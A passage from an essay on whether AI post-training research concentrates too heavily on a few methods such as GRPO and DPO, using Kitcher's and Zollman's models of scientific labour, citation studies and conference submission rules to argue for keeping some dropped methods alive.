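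$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t + c_0 - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

$B$ is 0 for a paper whose citations rise steadily to 100 in year ten, and 450 for a paper that has no citations until it gets 100 in year ten. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between "sleeping beauties" and ordinary papers, so long delays are extreme cases of a common pattern. Many of the most delayed papers became popular when researchers in another discipline found a use for them.

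Language researchers may be especially likely to overlook older work. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues analysed about 71,500 natural language processing papers. Of the papers these cited, 62% were at most five years old and only 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of citations rose from 1990 to 2014 and then fell. If that pattern holds, most papers written in 2026 will cite little from 2016, the year the quantiliser and CIRL papers came out.

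Neither study shows that the neglected work was good. Papers in a fast-growing field cite recent work partly because most of the field's work is recent. Researchers also stop citing ideas once everyone knows them. For example, many people use the Bradley–Terry formula without looking up the 1952 paper.

Revivals are an even worse guide to how much a field has lost, because people mostly hear about the ones that worked. Suppose researchers drop 100 methods, of which five would be useful today. Someone retests the ten most promising and finds four of the five. Judging by those ten, the field was wrong to drop 40% of the methods, but the true figure is 5%. The cases here have the same bias, since they are well-known ideas that people still argue about.

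For a fairer estimate, researchers would need to retest a random sample of dropped methods, including obscure ones, on current models. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as the same method. Otherwise they could count *DeepSeekMath-V2* as a success for process supervision, or best-of-$n$ sampling as a success for quantilisers, and almost any old idea would seem to have come back.

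## Does a field learn faster when most researchers use one method?

When most researchers use one method, they learn about it faster but find out little about the alternatives. This matters for methods that people dropped for being too expensive or needing stronger models, since somebody has to keep working on them, or at least remember to try them again.

### The case for concentration

Researchers who share methods can compare their results. Duede and Evans argue that without agreed data, methods and standards of proof, scientists couldn't judge one another's work or trust results they lack the expertise to check. Li could compare DPO with 19 alternatives for a few hundred dollars because all the methods fitted into one framework. Even *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which says homogeneity "kills research", accepts that shared tools and benchmarks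 create momentum.

In the 1960s, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the best-known argument for committing to one approach. Most research is what Kuhn called normal science, in which people take a shared set of assumptions and model solutions for granted. Because they don't have to defend the foundations, they can work on detailed problems that would otherwise seem too narrow. They also know what to expect, so they notice when something goes wrong. If competent people keep failing to solve a problem with a method they know well, the fault is probably in the method.

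GRPO's history fits this account. About two months after R1 made the algorithm popular, researchers had found and corrected faults in its formula. Those faults might have remained for years if only a handful of people had used the method.

Safety researchers have a further reason to concentrate on the methods companies use, because a flaw in a training method does little harm if nobody trains with it. This is a strong argument for some work on current methods, but a weaker one for working on nothing else, because companies may change methods before a project finishes. The large replication of emergent misalignment took about as long to appear as open research took to move from DPO to checkable rewards. Outsiders also often don't know which methods companies use.

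### Kitcher's division of labour

Kuhn also recognised a problem with commitment. If every scientist applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all change theories at once, and nobody would have developed the new theory far enough to test it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) models this problem mathematically.

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and have two methods to try. They all agree that method A is more promising than method B, so they all use A. But only B can reveal the structure, so they still haven't found it.

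In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that method $i$ succeeds when $n$ people work on it is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of success with unlimited effort and $k$ sets how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are ten researchers, $p_A$ is 0.5, $p_B$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 0.5. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up.

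| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance A succeeds | Chance B succeeds | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.7% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 48.5% | 23.3% | 71.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 47.5% | 25.9% | 73.5% |

The best split is six people on A and four on B. The tenth person on A adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an answer, whereas the first person on B adds 11.8. But a researcher who only wants to use the method more likely to work will choose A, because working alone they would have a 19.7% chance of success with A and 11.8% with B. A looks even better when others are already using it.

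Assuming that only one method can work exaggerates the benefit of splitting up. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the six–four split has a 61% chance of producing an answer, which is still well above 49.7%.

Kitcher suggests that selfish researchers may do better. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten researchers use A, each has a 5% chance of winning, and one who switches to B more than doubles their chances. Researchers keep switching until seven use A and three use B, which is nearly the best split.

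The incentive to choose a less crowded method is probably weaker in post-training. The chemists in Kitcher's model compete for one prize, which makes a crowded method less attractive. A conference can accept dozens of papers on variants of GRPO and give researchers credit for each one. Researchers in post-training therefore lose much less by working on a crowded method than the chemists do, and they also get to use software that already works.

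Some methods also need a minimum number of people before they produce anything. Kitcher models this with a curve in which a method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose 100 researchers face the same values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, and each method reaches its full potential with 30 people. The community has an 80% chance of success if at least 30 people work on each method, compared with 50% if everyone uses A. But when everyone uses A, one person who switches to B alone has a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.5% for staying. If ten people switch together, each has a 0.8% chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can move a whole group may help a large field to explore.

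Science has sometimes benefited from people who held on to an unpopular idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on the theory, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence.

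### Zollman's model of shared results

Kitcher's researchers know how promising each method is. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), researchers have to find out by trying the methods and looking at one another's results. The model, which comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works as follows:

1. Everyone knows how well the old method works. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse.
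2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better, and uses whichever method they currently favour.
3. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. They choose again, and the process repeats until everyone has dropped the new method or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method from results with the old one, so if everyone drops the new method, they stop producing evidence that could change their minds.

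Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment really is better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, of a kind that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four see both results, the most optimistic researcher's odds become

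$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.86,$$

which is a probability of 0.46. The others are more pessimistic, so all four use the old treatment from then on. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the optimist had seen only their own result, they would still have put the probability at 0.56 and run another trial.

Zollman's researchers go wrong even though they share all their results, because a run of bad luck leads them all to stop testing at the same time. This differs from an informational cascade, in which people see others' choices but not their evidence.

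Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks. In the cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds one person who is connected to everyone, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle reached the right answer most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it did reach it. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. The share of possible connections that existed best predicted how often a network reached the right answer, and fewer connections were better. One very prominent member did no harm beyond that of the connections they added.

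The history of ulcer research resembles the model. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach biopsies found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because its stain shows the relevant species poorly. By the usual account, most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 30 years later and won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

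### Only for hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's result depends heavily on the simulation's parameters. In the original simulations, the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each make 1,000 attempts per round, the cycle's advantage in reliability is below two percentage points when the new method succeeds 51% of the time, and it disappears at 52.5%. The advantage grows with fewer attempts per round and shrinks with more researchers.

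The extra reliability can require far more time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

Fewer connections therefore help only when a community is small, its samples are small and the methods are nearly equal. In a batch of 1,000 attempts, the number of successes has a standard deviation of about 16, so a method that succeeds 51% of the time rather than 50% gains ten extra successes, or about 0.6 standard deviations. In Li's main comparison, scores varied between seeds by about 1.7 points, so a true difference of one point is also about 0.6 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, a single post-training run is about as informative as a batch in the 51% case, where connections made little difference.

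When methods really are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm. In Zollman's simulations, a community that settles on the worse method has one fewer success per thousand attempts. The choice could still matter if the methods differ in a way that the average score doesn't show. PPO and DPO differed in this way on safety when Ivison and colleagues trained models on votes from Chatbot Arena.

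The bigger concern for post-training is that researchers' errors are correlated, whereas in these models they are independent. Many groups tested new reinforcement learning methods on the same Qwen models, some of which improved even with random rewards, so gains could be wrongly credited to the new methods. Ten more groups with the same set-up would have made everyone more confident without correcting that mistake. Duede and Evans describe a general paradox in which scientists who share data, methods and colleagues trust one another's findings more, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Danchev and colleagues' study of drug claims is consistent with this.

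### Fast turnover in a field that changes slowly

In large fields, it can be hard for new work to get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 fields. They compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the predicted correlation between the two years' rankings was 0.25. In a field with 100,000, it was 0.74, so the same papers stayed at the top in much the same order.

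As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to its top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. In the largest fields, yearly citations to the most-cited papers held steady on average, while citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell about 17% a year. Chu and Evans suggest this happens because overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and because there are too many new ideas for any one to gradually gain a following.

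Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes, though field size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time. A stable list of most-cited papers doesn't prove that a field has stopped learning. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has held that position since 1982, and they agree that nobody would call the subject stagnant.

Post-training seems to contradict these findings, since it is part of a huge field and has changed its favourite method twice in about two years. One explanation is that the few papers that break through in large fields do so very quickly. Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper from 1980 took a median of nine years to join the top 0.1% in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. DPO and R1 were sudden hits of this kind, and almost everyone heard about them.

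The other explanation is that much of the turnover is superficial. The organisers of ICML, another leading machine learning conference, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). Raising GRPO's upper clipping limit may be useful, but it doesn't change the source of the reward, the data or the use of fresh outputs. Counting such an edit as a new method would overstate how varied the field is.

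A change in method is better judged by whether it forces researchers to recheck old findings. The move from PPO to DPO did, because models no longer learned from answers they generated during training. The move from learned rewards to programs that check answers did too, because the two have different weaknesses. By that standard, post-training has had a few real changes since 2022 and hundreds of variants.

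Studies of AI research as a whole also suggest that methods can change quickly while the range of topics narrows:

- Khanbayov and Kurban found that conference papers were concentrating on fewer themes than in 2017–2020. The trend was clearest at ACL, a language-processing conference, where the five largest topics took a steadily growing share and older specialities such as grammatical error correction levelled off or shrank.
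- *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics and found that their popularity changed rapidly even as deep learning became more dominant.
- *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found almost no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022, but describes computer science as coalescing around deep learning and generative AI.

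*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) argues that a big breakthrough could slow later progress by drawing researchers' attention away from other ideas. The next breakthrough may have to combine some of those ideas with the current approach.

AI research has concentrated on one method before. Duede and Evans recount how symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules, had early success at chess and theorem proving and drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. Those successes were partly misleading, because researchers began with the problems that suited symbolic AI best. But computers were also too weak, and data too scarce, for neural networks to do much at the time. Moving half the field to neural networks in 1970 would probably have wasted a lot of effort, but keeping a small group working on them was worthwhile.

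### Which assumptions fit post-training?

In Zollman's networks, researchers learn from neighbours who run similar trials. In post-training, one company can inform everyone at once by publishing a model, as DeepSeek did with R1. Most readers can't afford to repeat the main training run, so the first result influences the field far more than any later one.

Researchers may also wait for someone else to pay for the next experiment. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) studies this free-riding in an economic model. People in the model run fewer experiments when they can easily see others' results, so a well-connected community spreads existing knowledge better but produces less new knowledge. The incentive to wait should be especially strong when an experiment costs millions of dollars and its result will be public within months.

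Closed laboratories preserved some variety in the field by staying with RLHF while open recipes turned to DPO. But these companies kept their methods secret, so researchers elsewhere couldn't learn much from that variety.

In the models, a method's value also never changes, which is clearly wrong for post-training. SimPO's ranking depended on model size in Li's experiments, and debate worked better once language models had improved. A fair test can therefore go out of date, and a field that never repeats it may keep rejecting a method that has become useful.

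But researchers can return to a dropped training method much more easily than the researchers in Zollman's model can. Work on one method often reveals something about another, since they share code, data and reward models. Small models are also cheap to train, and they were enough to show that REINFORCE could still compete with DPO and GRPO. A dropped method is more likely to stay dropped if it needs a new pretraining run, many human judges or a frontier model, because few groups can afford to try it again.

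### Ways to keep a variety of methods

Reducing communication, as Zollman's model suggests, is a poor remedy for post-training because it would deprive researchers of data when data is already scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some researchers keep testing both methods even when one looks worse, or to require more evidence before the field accepts or rejects a method. They also discuss a related model in which each researcher tries the less promising method a fixed share of the time. Sparse networks do better when that share is small, but complete networks do better when it is larger, so a field that explores enough can share its results freely.

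These remedies work by keeping several approaches alive while the field is still deciding. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many seemingly different ways of improving group decisions do this. One of the simplest comes from *Better than Best*, which simulates groups working on a complex problem. Groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. In post-training, a laboratory might adopt a good recipe other than the most popular one. But the variety has to end at some point, because any group that keeps using a worse method gets worse results than it could.

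A funder could set aside part of its budget for methods that few people use. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* calls for institutions that protect diverse attention, and grants are probably the most direct way to do this. Choosing the projects is difficult because reviewers tend to favour familiar methods, and a method may well be unpopular for good reason. A funder could reject weak proposals first and then draw lots among the rest. It should also pay for negative results, or researchers will have a reason to keep defending a method that has failed.

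Kitcher's formula can't determine how much effort to reserve for other methods, since nobody knows each method's true prospects. But it does suggest that a small reserve provides much of the benefit. In the ten-person example, moving one researcher to B achieves about half the possible gain. If B's prospects were 0.05 instead of 0.3, one researcher would achieve about two-thirds of a much smaller gain.

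A team of two or three people could keep the code for a few dropped methods working and rerun a standard set of tests whenever a much stronger open model comes out. For methods that work on small models, computing might cost only a few thousand dollars a year. Debate, process supervision and penalties on side effects would be good candidates, since nobody has refuted them. The team can notice when a method becomes promising, but if progress then requires many people, as in Kitcher's second example, a funder has to be ready to expand the team quickly. The researchers also take a career risk by working on something unfashionable, so they need longer contracts than most grants provide.

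**Limits on submissions.** For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one on which no author is qualified to review. The organisers want to protect reviewers from a surge in papers, many written largely by AI, and don't claim that the limits will increase the variety of methods. The cap of 20 will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The other rule will probably have more effect, because about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 (roughly 3,900 papers) had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who submitted more than one such paper.

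That rule could even reduce variety. The organisers say many papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent, though these papers were accepted about half as often as those with an author on the programme committee. They acknowledge that the limit may constrain established researchers from other disciplines, who are among those most likely to bring in an unfamiliar method. Chu and Evans warn that if authors can publish fewer papers and nothing else changes, they may choose safe work that builds on well-known papers. A researcher with one slot might well submit a small improvement to GRPO instead of a risky test of debate.

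ICML's rule comes closer to addressing the problem of near-identical variants. Authors who submit several papers on related topics must cite and discuss each one in the others, and the conference may reject all their submissions if they don't. This discourages a group from splitting one idea into several papers, but it doesn't help when many groups each submit one variant. To address that, reviewers would have to ask what a new variant adds to the existing ones, and give a careful comparison of existing methods at least as much credit as a new method.
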